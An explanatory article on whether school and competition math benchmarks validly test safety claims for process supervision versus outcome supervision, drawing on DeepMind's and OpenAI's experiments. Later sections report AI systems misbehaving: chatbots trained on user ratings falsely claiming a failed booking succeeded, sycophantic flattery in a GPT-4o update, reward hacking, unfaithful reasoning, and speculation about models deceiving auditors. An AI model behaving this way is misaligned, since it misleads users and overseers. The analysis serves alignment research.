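# Whether mathematics benchmarks are a valid test of claims for process supervision

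## What process supervision promises and why it was tested on mathematics

Process supervision is a way of training artificial intelligence (AI) models by giving feedback on each intermediate step of their work, rather than only on the final result, as in outcome supervision. The distinction matters most for language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Since 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that process supervision makes AI systems safer and easier to oversee. The best-known experiments comparing the two methods used school and competition mathematics, which differs in several ways from the work the safety argument is about.

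A word problem shows how the methods differ. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? A model might write:

1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. A dozen is 12, so Beth has 12 × 8 = 96 cookies.
3. Each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies.

Outcome supervision compares only the final answer, 6, with the stored answer. In process supervision, a person or another model marks each of the three lines. If the model misreads the problem and writes that Beth bakes four dozen cookies on each of two days, it still gets 8 dozen, and the remaining lines still lead to 6. Outcome supervision rewards this solution in full, while process supervision marks the first line as wrong. A solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning is called a spurious solution.

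Because a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, evaluating it requires two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which its final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a wrong step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), from DeepMind, reports the two separately because wrong answers are easier to filter out than wrong steps behind right answers.

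People cannot grade every solution by hand, so trainers build a second model, a reward model, to do the grading. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels and scores a whole solution. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels and scores each step. To compare whole solutions, a team at OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied the step scores together:

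score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the PRM's probability that step i is correct, and the product represents the probability that every step is correct. If three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the product is about 0.85. If they have probabilities of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99, it is about 0.29, so one doubtful step makes the product low even when the other steps look good.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one with the highest score. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) did this with 100 solutions per problem and a "verifier", which would now be called an ORM. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, apparently because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Trainers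 can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model that writes the solutions towards whatever scores well. The corresponding danger is reward hacking, where the model gets a high reward in a way the designer did not want.

### Ought's case for supervising steps

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, April 2022) is the best-known statement of the safety argument. The post explains why their organisation, Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, was committed to process-based systems. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people break a task into parts they understand and supervise each reasoning step directly. At the other, end-to-end optimisation adjusts all the parts of a system at once to improve one final measure. An AI adviser on business decisions could sit at either end. Developers could train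 it on the returns that followed its past advice, or train it to imitate decisions that a careful supervisor thought were good before the results were known.

People already trust much work without having seen its outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by reasoning about the sediment around them. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI to help with such tasks, including forecasts over decades, policy decisions and research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Outcome data for these tasks is expensive or impossible to collect, but it is plentiful for keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in short conversations. A field that can train only on outcomes will therefore get good at engagement and persuasion before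 it gets good at the tasks Stuhlmüller and Byun cared about.

Their other reason applies when outcome data does exist. Nobody can write down a complete measure of a good long-term result, so developers use proxies, which do not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A capable enough system will raise the proxy score in whatever way is easiest, including compromising sensors or corrupting institutions. People may avoid this if they understand the role of each part of the system and have built each part on an argument that it will fill that role.

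All of this assumes that someone can split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun called this the fundamental problem for process-based systems. They also admitted that market incentives favor end-to-end training. If a system with well-understood parts is judged by one overall measure, training it end to end will almost always improve that measure, but the parts will lose their separate meaning. Computer vision and language processing had both already moved to end-to-end training. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself, since one component could reject any change that blurred the role of another, but they thought this protection was narrow.

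Ivan Vendrov, replying on the forum where the post appeared, did not believe in the protection. He saw no reason for the people who maintain a system to add such a rule, since in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimise end to end. He thought cost was more likely to discourage end-to-end optimisation. A robot arm that combines a general vision network with a general action network may be cheaper than one network trained for that arm alone, because many products can share the cost of training the general networks. Another participant answered that maintainers also have reason to be cautious, since a system optimised only for an outcome measure may misbehave in conditions that its training did not cover. A further reply raised concerns that nobody has written down the right processes for models to follow, and that fixed processes could limit a model's creativity.

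Vendrov's other, more fundamental objection is that if an engineer knows which outcome a system was optimising and in what environment, its behaviour may be easier to predict than that of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. On that view, scarce human attention should go into specifying the outcome better. The objection has some force against elaborate systems with many modules, but less against the version researchers went on to test, in which one language model writes a few lines of reasoning and a person marks them.

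### Five claims under one name

Advocates of process supervision have made at least five separate claims for it:

1. It improves performance, so that models give more right answers.
2. It produces correct steps, and so lowers trace error.
3. It produces reasoning that people can follow.
4. It gives a model no incentive to tamper with its own evaluation.
5. It works on tasks where nobody can check the outcome.

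The claim about performance matters for safety because developers under competitive pressure to release the most capable model may decline to use safer methods that perform worse. Researchers call this loss of performance, which safer methods sometimes bring, an alignment tax. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning With Process Supervision* (2023) reported a negative tax in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes allowed that the tax might be zero or negative for the systems of the day, but predicted a very high one for systems powerful enough to transform the world. He argued that a step that makes sense only in light of the whole project so far will look poor to an auditor who examines that step alone.

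A proof can be correct in every line and still be too hard for a reader to follow. Legibility is how well a reader can tell from a written solution whether it is right. Training with outcome rewards may make solutions less legible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with outcome rewards, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. Outcome rewards may not be the only cause, because DeepSeek attributed the mixing to a base model trained on several languages.

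Even a legible solution may be unfaithful, in that the written reasoning is not the reasoning that produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network without being written down. Byrnes raised the same worry in objecting to the term "process-based", which covers both the plan to supervise the printed steps and the hope that nothing else important is happening behind them. Safety ultimately requires overseeability, meaning that an overseer who is weaker than the system, or short of time, can detect and correct its bad behaviour.

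The argument about tampering depends on which events can affect a reward. Uesato and colleagues imagined an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If its reward is their total satisfaction, it can increase that reward by nudging them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant may still happen to change its users' tastes, but the change no longer affects the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not encourage it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, extends the hope to sub-goals such as deception and acquiring resources, on the ground that human reviewers would mark such steps down as they came up. Byrnes accepted much of this but objected that a model may learn to aim at approval itself, by writing explanations that persuade its auditors and, where they cannot check, deceive them. Byrnes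 thought this much less bad than a model learning to manipulate people into helping it escape.

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggested using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists, and process feedback elsewhere. But process feedback requires people to understand how to do the task. Engineers can optimise a chip layout for power consumption and area without knowing how a good layout comes about, whereas step-by-step feedback would need detailed expertise in chip design. Where people understand a task poorly and cannot measure its result, neither kind of feedback is reliable.

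### GSM8K and MATH

The problem about Beth's cookies comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. Human writers composed the problems and explained the solutions in ordinary language. Each solution takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. Cobbe's team wanted problems that were difficult but not impossible for the largest models of 2021, and they kept the problems varied so that a model could not succeed by relying on a few templates.

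Uesato and colleagues chose GSM8K for their comparison because it was a competitive benchmark and already contained written reasoning. They kept to one dataset because finding annotators who can judge reasoning is a large upfront expense. They acknowledged that the narrow dataset ruled out studying certain safety problems, but said it allowed "a clean comparison between outcome- and process-based approaches".

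*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark, MATH, which has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions in seven subjects, each with a worked solution. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different groups of two he can choose. Either both marbles are yellow, which gives one group, or their colours differ, which gives 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to see that the problem splits into two cases. This kind of difficulty attracted Hendrycks and colleagues, who called mathematics a valuable testbed for problem-solving, by which they meant picking good heuristics from a large set and chaining them together. They gave 20 of the problems to university students, who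 had an hour to work by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of the time solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test set.

Lightman and colleagues chose MATH because it was much harder than GSM8K but could still be graded automatically. A program could supply all the outcome feedback, so people had to label only the steps.

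### What is unusual about these benchmarks

GSM8K and MATH both have an answer key, a stored list of correct final answers. Every GSM8K answer is an integer, and MATH solutions end in a boxed expression that a program compares with the stored one after standardizing the format. The key makes outcome supervision easy and accurate, but process supervision also relied on it. Lightman and colleagues showed the correct final answer to the people who labelled steps, and used the key to find convincing solutions with wrong final answers for them to label. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution. Someone judging the steps of a thirty-year forecast would have neither a known answer nor a reference solution.

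The solutions are also short and stay at a human level. A competent labeller can hold all of Beth's or Tom's problem in mind at once, so the overseer is seldom less capable than the model. Newer mathematical tests are harder than the ones used in the experiments that made the case for process supervision. *MathNet* (2026) contains 30,676 Olympiad-level problems, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model, already scored 78.4% on its problem-solving task.

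School mathematics also divides neatly into steps, each roughly one calculation or inference that a reader can usually call right or wrong. The steps are distinct partly because Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each one on a new line. Other kinds of reasoning are harder to divide and check. DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons: fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to judge, and model-based process rewards lead to reward hacking.

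Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the final answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right reasoning. In other tasks, bad behaviour can increase the reward, as when a model manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction. Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, thought that MATH arguably over-emphasised right answers reached by wrong reasoning. The two views are compatible. A faulty count can happen to produce a short answer such as 7, so spurious solutions are more common than in a task with a long and specific result, but faulty counting doesn't systematically help the model in the way manipulation does.

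Finally, a model solving these problems can only write text, which cannot alter the answer key or change the preferences of the person who wrote the key. Such a benchmark cannot show that process supervision removes an incentive to tamper, because the model has nothing to tamper with under either method.

External validity, or whether a result holds in other settings that matter, is an unusually pressing question here because Stuhlmüller and Byun recommended process supervision above all for work whose outcomes nobody can check, while the leading experiments tested it where a program can check the outcome instantly. Lightman and colleagues did not expect easy-to-check answers to remain available in more complex domains, and OpenAI wrote that nobody knew how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics. A reader of the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers,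 complained that the experiments were about capabilities and related to safety only by analogy. Mathematics may even be where process supervision is least needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the checkable answers of mathematics and code as a reason why DeepSeek-R1 could do without a PRM, and adds that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

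Researchers still had a good reason to choose mathematics. To compare two training methods, they need a measure of success that depends on neither, and an answer key provides one. But mathematics also gives both methods accurate labels that they would lack in policy work. Outcome supervision gets them from the answer key, so the results may understate what process supervision could add in policy work. Process supervision gets them because the steps are short and separable, so the results may also overstate its benefit by as much.

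## Grade-school word problems: DeepMind's 2022 comparison and its own warning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. They trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model on GSM8K, and the best got 12.7% of the test problems wrong. These scores are now outdated, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists GSM8K among the older benchmarks that researchers consider saturated. The comparison is still worth studying because the team measured the reasoning as well as the answers and gave reasons to expect different results outside mathematics.

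### Similar answers, different reasoning

The most process-based version was trained to imitate step-by-step human solutions to the training problems. The most outcome-based version started with only five worked solutions in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team trained it on those that a program found had the correct final answer. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best result. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions per problem, and the team took either the most common answer or one selected using a reward model.

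| Trained on | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
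| Own solutions that an ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |

Without a reward model, the two methods' final-answer error rates differed by 1.2 percentage points, or about 16 of the 1,319 test problems, so process supervision had little advantage in performance. It also needed much more human writing, hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per problem instead of one to four.

The difference in trace error was larger, 19.8% against 11.4%, but much less certain. For each version, two raters read the solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly. At the low end of each range, a solution counts as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and at the high end it counts if either did. The two ranges mostly overlap. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but they would often have agreed by chance because most solutions were sound. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance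 and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

Raters had agreed far more often (kappa of 0.915) when they looked for the first mistake in training solutions, which came from problems the model usually got wrong. Uesato and colleagues explained that a wrong final answer tends to come with a clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Human labels were therefore least reliable on spurious solutions, which process supervision is supposed to catch and outcome supervision cannot.

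The flaws varied widely. One problem says that Tyrion uses six face masks a day and asks how many he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the correct answer, 12. In another, a class has 30 boys, and the model repeatedly wrote that it had 3, yet still reached the correct total of 123 children. A third solution counted as flawed only because a rater objected to a blank line before the answer, though the team thought the solution was correct.

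In the main comparison, the process-based version learned from examples of good human reasoning, and nobody marked the steps it wrote. Its lower trace error may therefore be due as much to those examples as to supervision of individual steps.

### An outcome reward model that judges steps

The last row of the table is the most surprising. That version used no step labels and no human reasoning beyond the five solutions in the prompt, yet its trace error was 5.5%, against 12.4% for the outcome-trained version above it. The main difference was that the team trained it on solutions an ORM scored highly, instead of all those with right answers, and the ORM had itself learned only from final answers.

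To find out why, Uesato and colleagues examined the ORM's predictions after each step of a solution. In training, every step had been labelled "correct" or "incorrect" according to the solution's final answer. The team compared the predictions with these outcome labels and with human labels for each step, using 162 solutions containing 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

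Part of this gap could come from timing. If a solution goes wrong at its fourth step, the first step has the outcome label "incorrect" but the human label "correct". A reward model given only that first step cannot detect a mistake three steps later. But the team found much the same pattern when they looked only at final steps, where the two labels differ only for spurious solutions, so the ORM was apparently giving low scores to some solutions with correct answers.

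The team suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for an ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing, so checking the steps would be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. Their other results fit this explanation. When an ORM selected among solutions from the version trained on human writing, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with right answers, so an ORM that assessed only the answer should not have lowered it much.

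Cobbe and colleagues had already seen something similar. Their verifier did better when trained to make a prediction after every token than when trained to judge only the finished solution, and they guessed that this encouraged it to assess the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But they also found that small verifiers worked well on solutions from much larger models, and thought that verifiers might often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. An ORM may agree with human step labels because it has learned to recognise careless work, which is less reassuring than if it follows the argument.

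The results also don't show how much step labels add to a good ORM. Raters had labelled only 1,560 training solutions, so the team started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it. The two reward models were therefore closely related from the start. Their trace error rates were 3.5% and 4.4%, with overlapping ranges.

Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the ORM's behaviour might be specific to mathematics. It may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without written reasoning, and on how rare spurious solutions are, where wrong reasoning gives the right answer. They took the second idea from *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, in which Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a model to turn statements about pictures into small programs. A statement might say, for example, that a picture contained a small yellow item not touching any wall. Each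 program could return only "true" or "false", so a random program was right half the time. Requiring the right result on four pictures at once cut that chance to 1 in 16, but training on results alone still failed, partly because of spurious programs.

The method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same condition. It trains a reward model to write out its reasoning, label each step and predict the outcome, but rewards the model only for the prediction. This is supposed to produce good step labels when the model must track which steps are valid to predict the outcome correctly. The training has no such effect when a solution can succeed without valid steps.

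### When a wrong step does not spoil the answer

Uesato and colleagues expected process-based and outcome-based feedback to agree more closely in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, than in tasks where bad behaviour can raise the score. If they are right, experiments on mathematics understate how much safer process supervision is.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 600 sound and 400 flawed, and its developers train it further on those that earn a reward.

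| Effect of flaws | Sound solutions rewarded | Flawed solutions rewarded | Flawed share of rewarded set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually spoil the answer | 600 (100%) | 20 (5%) | 20 ÷ 620 ≈ 3% |
| Spoil it half the time | 600 (100%) | 200 (50%) | 200 ÷ 800 = 25% |
| Raise the score | 420 (70%) | 360 (90%) | 360 ÷ 780 ≈ 46% |

An ideal step grader would reject all 400 flawed solutions in every case. In the first case that hardly improves on outcome supervision, which has already cut the flawed share from 40% to 3%. In the last, outcome supervision makes matters worse. More generally, if a share f of solutions is flawed, and sound and flawed solutions earn rewards at rates a and b, then

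flawed share of rewarded set = fb ÷ (fb + (1 − f)a)

This is greater than f whenever b is greater than a. Each round multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound solutions by b ÷ a, so the effect compounds. If the model reproduced the rewarded mixture exactly and the rates stayed fixed, five rounds would reduce the flawed share to about 2% in the second case and raise it to about 70% in the third.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved a similar result for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. With a large group, the average training signal is

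sound solutions: (1 − p)(a − b) ÷ σ

flawed solutions: −p(a − b) ÷ σ

where p is the share of sound solutions and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the first case above, sound solutions get +0.78 and flawed ones −1.17. In the third, the signs reverse, to −0.19 and +0.29. The theorem assumes that a is greater than b, which Wen and colleagues call "logical coherence", and they acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

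Even where the assumption holds, outcome training leaves some flaws behind. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and had another model check its reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 training steps, when the model was answering nearly all the easier training questions correctly, a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws. One likely reason is that flawed solutions vary widely in how often they reach the right answer, which a single success rate doesn't show. Selection by final answer quickly removes an arithmetic slip that changes the result, but it doesn't select against a remark that leaves the result unchanged, such as Tyrion's two days in a day.

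*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the spurious solutions of a small outcome-trained model into several kinds. Some contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, such as a wrong sign on a number when the question asks for its absolute value. Others use an invalid method that happens to give the right number. In a "miracle step", the correct value appears without derivation after confused or invalid work.

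Miracle steps are troubling because a mistake in the written steps can spoil the answer only if the model uses those steps to reach it. The GSM8K models of 2021 mostly relied on their written steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to answer without writing any, the share of problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. More recent models can often answer without relying on written steps. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used outcome rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, some of them mathematical. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer in 18 of the 40 tasks.

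Training the model to answer directly worked about as well in tasks where its reasoning had come to have little influence on the answer and had become too vague for another model to recover the answer from it. In these tasks, a right answer is poor evidence of right reasoning. Yu and colleagues were able to improve matters by first training the model on a small set of good written reasoning. Similarly, DeepMind's version trained on human solutions had lower trace error.

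Models also produce more spurious solutions on harder mathematics. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts with doctoral-level training look for mistakes in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. The MATH figure fits the view of OpenAI's researchers that MATH has too many spurious solutions. Zheng and colleagues took the results as a sign that rewarding final answers alone has limits.

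These figures do not prove that mistakes become less damaging as problems get harder. Suppose that 90% of solutions to a hard problem are flawed and that only 5% of those reach the right answer. Out of 1,000 solutions, 45 flawed ones and 100 sound ones would be rewarded, so 31% of the rewarded solutions would be flawed, close to the lower Olympiad figure. Training on right answers can therefore reinforce a lot of bad reasoning even if a wrong step nearly always spoils the answer. GSM8K thus favors outcome supervision partly because its problems are easy.

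### When bad behaviour raises the score

Software offers a rough measure of how much flawed work passes an automatic check outside mathematics. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents wrote for a benchmark of real software issues. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected roughly half. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, because they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They rejected many of the AI changes for style or project standards, not because the code was broken. Still, the tests missed far more flawed work than GSM8K's answer key seems to.

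User ratings can favour bad work, whereas software tests of this kind may only fail to detect it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in most of OpenAI's evaluations and with the users who tried it, but the company withdrew it within days.

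*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports worse behaviour in simulation. In one setting, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training on their ratings, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. This is the third case in the invented example, where flawed work earns more reward than sound work.

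The experiment supports the warning about outcome feedback, but it had no process-supervised model for comparison. Its details also suggest that supervising steps would not be enough. A grader who saw only what the user saw would approve the false message about the booking. In two of the four settings, the conversation was a single reply, so the rating was already feedback on one action. The chatbot still learned to encourage drug use or agree with extreme political opinions. Process supervision would help in these settings only if its graders knew more, or judged better, than the users.

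The same caution applies to the claim that mathematics understates the safety difference. The invented example assumes a step grader who rejects every flawed solution. If the grader approves 90% of flawed work and 70% of sound work, 46% of the solutions rewarded under process supervision are flawed too. Both methods look better in mathematics than they would in other domains, so the DeepMind experiment doesn't show which one's performance would drop more there.

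### Arguments the experiment did not test

In its only test beyond GSM8K, the team gave its models 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH without further training. Six versions had final-answer error rates between 63.2% and 67.7%, with no trend by type of supervision. The outcome-trained version had an error rate of 65.7%, and the one trained on human solutions 67.6%. The team reported only final-answer error for these problems, so it left open whether the lower trace error would carry over even to slightly different mathematics.

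Uesato and colleagues did find one practical benefit that may come from better reasoning. When a reward model could skip the 30% of GSM8K problems on which its confidence was lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the version trained on human solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM), but only about threefold for the outcome-trained version. They suggested that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps are sound, but said that this needed more investigation.

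"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" describes two other motivations for process feedback as "yet to be empirically validated". One is that it removes the incentive to tamper with evaluation, which GSM8K could not test. The other is that it favours reasoning people can understand. The closest evidence in the paper is that outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the trace error of the model trained on human solutions from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and trace error measures correctness rather than legibility.

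## Competition problems: OpenAI's 2023 claim that the safer method also performs better

Six months after DeepMind's comparison, Lightman and colleagues ran a similar one at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and many more human labels. DeepMind had found little difference in final-answer error between process and outcome supervision. On MATH, process supervision led to more correct answers than outcome supervision, and OpenAI concluded that it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. If that held in general, developers would have a commercial reason to choose process supervision.

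The team began with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained on human preferences. One copy, the generator, wrote every solution, and two others became the reward models. Human labellers marked the steps of each solution as positive, negative or neutral, and nearly always stopped at the first negative one. They produced PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, whereas DeepMind's raters had labelled 1,560 solutions. The ORM learned from over ten times as many solutions as PRM800K contains, and a program graded them.

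The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The team kept the solution that each reward model scored highest and used a program to check its final answer. As a baseline, they took the most common answer. They then repeated the test on exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, with 100 solutions per question. The exams were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and two rounds of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

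| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All recent exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH was 5.8 percentage points, or 29 problems, and it grew as the generator produced more solutions per problem. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse with more solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen on GSM8K, but the PRM's did not.

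On all three AP exams the ORM did worse than a majority vote, which uses no reward model. It came out ahead overall only because of the AMC questions, which resemble MATH. The PRM's training on competition mathematics carried over to chemistry and physics better than the ORM's did. This is some evidence of external validity, but the exams are small (the 17.8-point lead in calculus is eight questions) and, like MATH, they have short solutions and an answer key. Lightman and colleagues wrote only of "a modest amount of distribution shift".

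"Let's Verify Step by Step" explains the advantage of the process reward model (PRM) by credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. Suppose 95% of the solutions to a hard problem are wrong. Learning that one more is wrong gives −log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.07 bits of information. If the solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning which step contains it gives another log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits. A PRM gets this location from the label, while an outcome reward model (ORM) has to infer it from many examples.

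However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so they differed in more than the kind of feedback. To isolate the effect of feedback, the team trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Some small models were trained on the PRM's labels for each step, some on its single label for the whole solution, and some on whether the final answer was correct. Step labels worked best and answer checking worst. Step labels did better than whole-solution labels because they show where a mistake is. Whole-solution labels probably did better than answer checking because answer checking marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

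The whole-solution verdicts were an unusual kind of outcome supervision, because a developer could not have produced them without step labels. They came from the large PRM, which was trained on the step labels in PRM800K and marked a solution correct only if it rated every step acceptable.

### Whether the tax was negative

OpenAI's negative alignment tax on MATH is the outcome-supervised reward model's (ORM's) score minus the process-supervised reward model's (PRM's), or 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 points. But the experiment does not establish that the PRM system is safer than the ORM system.

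Both scores come from the same generator, which was not rewarded for good steps. OpenAI announced that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and that process supervision trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. But in the experiment, it used step labels only to train the reward model that ranked finished solutions. The paper says that it deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning on the generator, which it calls a natural next step.

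The omission matters because ranking puts much less pressure on a reward model than training does. Best-of-1,860 can only return a solution that the generator already writes occasionally. Reinforcement learning can move a model towards text it would almost never have written, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The PRM did make mistakes, including one on a problem where Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem asks how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, but did not account for Bob having two balls of that colour to choose from. It therefore answered 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the PRM missed the error.

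The study also measured no safety property. It graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers and, unlike DeepMind's, did not report trace error. Given what it had learned, the PRM probably chose solutions with fewer wrong steps than the ORM did, but the 78.2% figure does not measure that.

The choice of scoring rule shows how the aims of performance and safety can differ. Labellers could mark a step neutral if it was subtly misleading. Counting neutral steps as good gave the score of 78.2%, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%. The team used the first rule because it scored best. The difference is only four problems and could be due to chance, but someone choosing a rule for safety would have had reason to prefer the stricter one despite its slightly lower score.

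Others counted the result simply as a capability gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) put the relative improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, and estimated that a developer would otherwise have needed about eight times as much training compute to achieve it. Fine-tuning the reward model took only about 0.001% of the compute used for pre-training. That figure leaves out the cost of human labelling, which is the main extra cost of process supervision when outcome labels come free from an answer key.

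The paper says that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax" and adds a caveat about other domains two sentences later. OpenAI's announcement includes the limit in the claim itself, with the words "at least in the math domain". *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* predicts a very big alignment tax for far more capable systems, and neither version of OpenAI's claim contradicts that prediction.

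Readers on LessWrong were sceptical. One suspected "alignment washing" and asked what alignment could mean in solving mathematics problems and what an unaligned chain of thought would look like. Another expressed mock surprise that better training data, which took more human effort, had produced a better result.

The sarcasm is partly fair, since step labels do contain more information. But the experiment with small models used the same solutions and the same labeller for both methods. It therefore showed that knowing where a mistake occurs is useful in itself, which was not obvious after DeepMind's result.

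The earlier paper by Uesato and colleagues has the best answer to the question of what unaligned reasoning means in mathematics. Their model wrote that there are two days in a day, yet still reached the correct answer of 12 in a problem about Tyrion's face masks. A chain of thought in mathematics is unaligned when, like this one, it satisfies the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to reward. This is harmless in mathematics, but it has the same structure as an assistant raising its satisfaction ratings by misleading users. This definition gives OpenAI's claim a meaning, but the evidence for the claim is still missing because Lightman and colleagues did not count how many of the solutions chosen by the PRM were of this kind.

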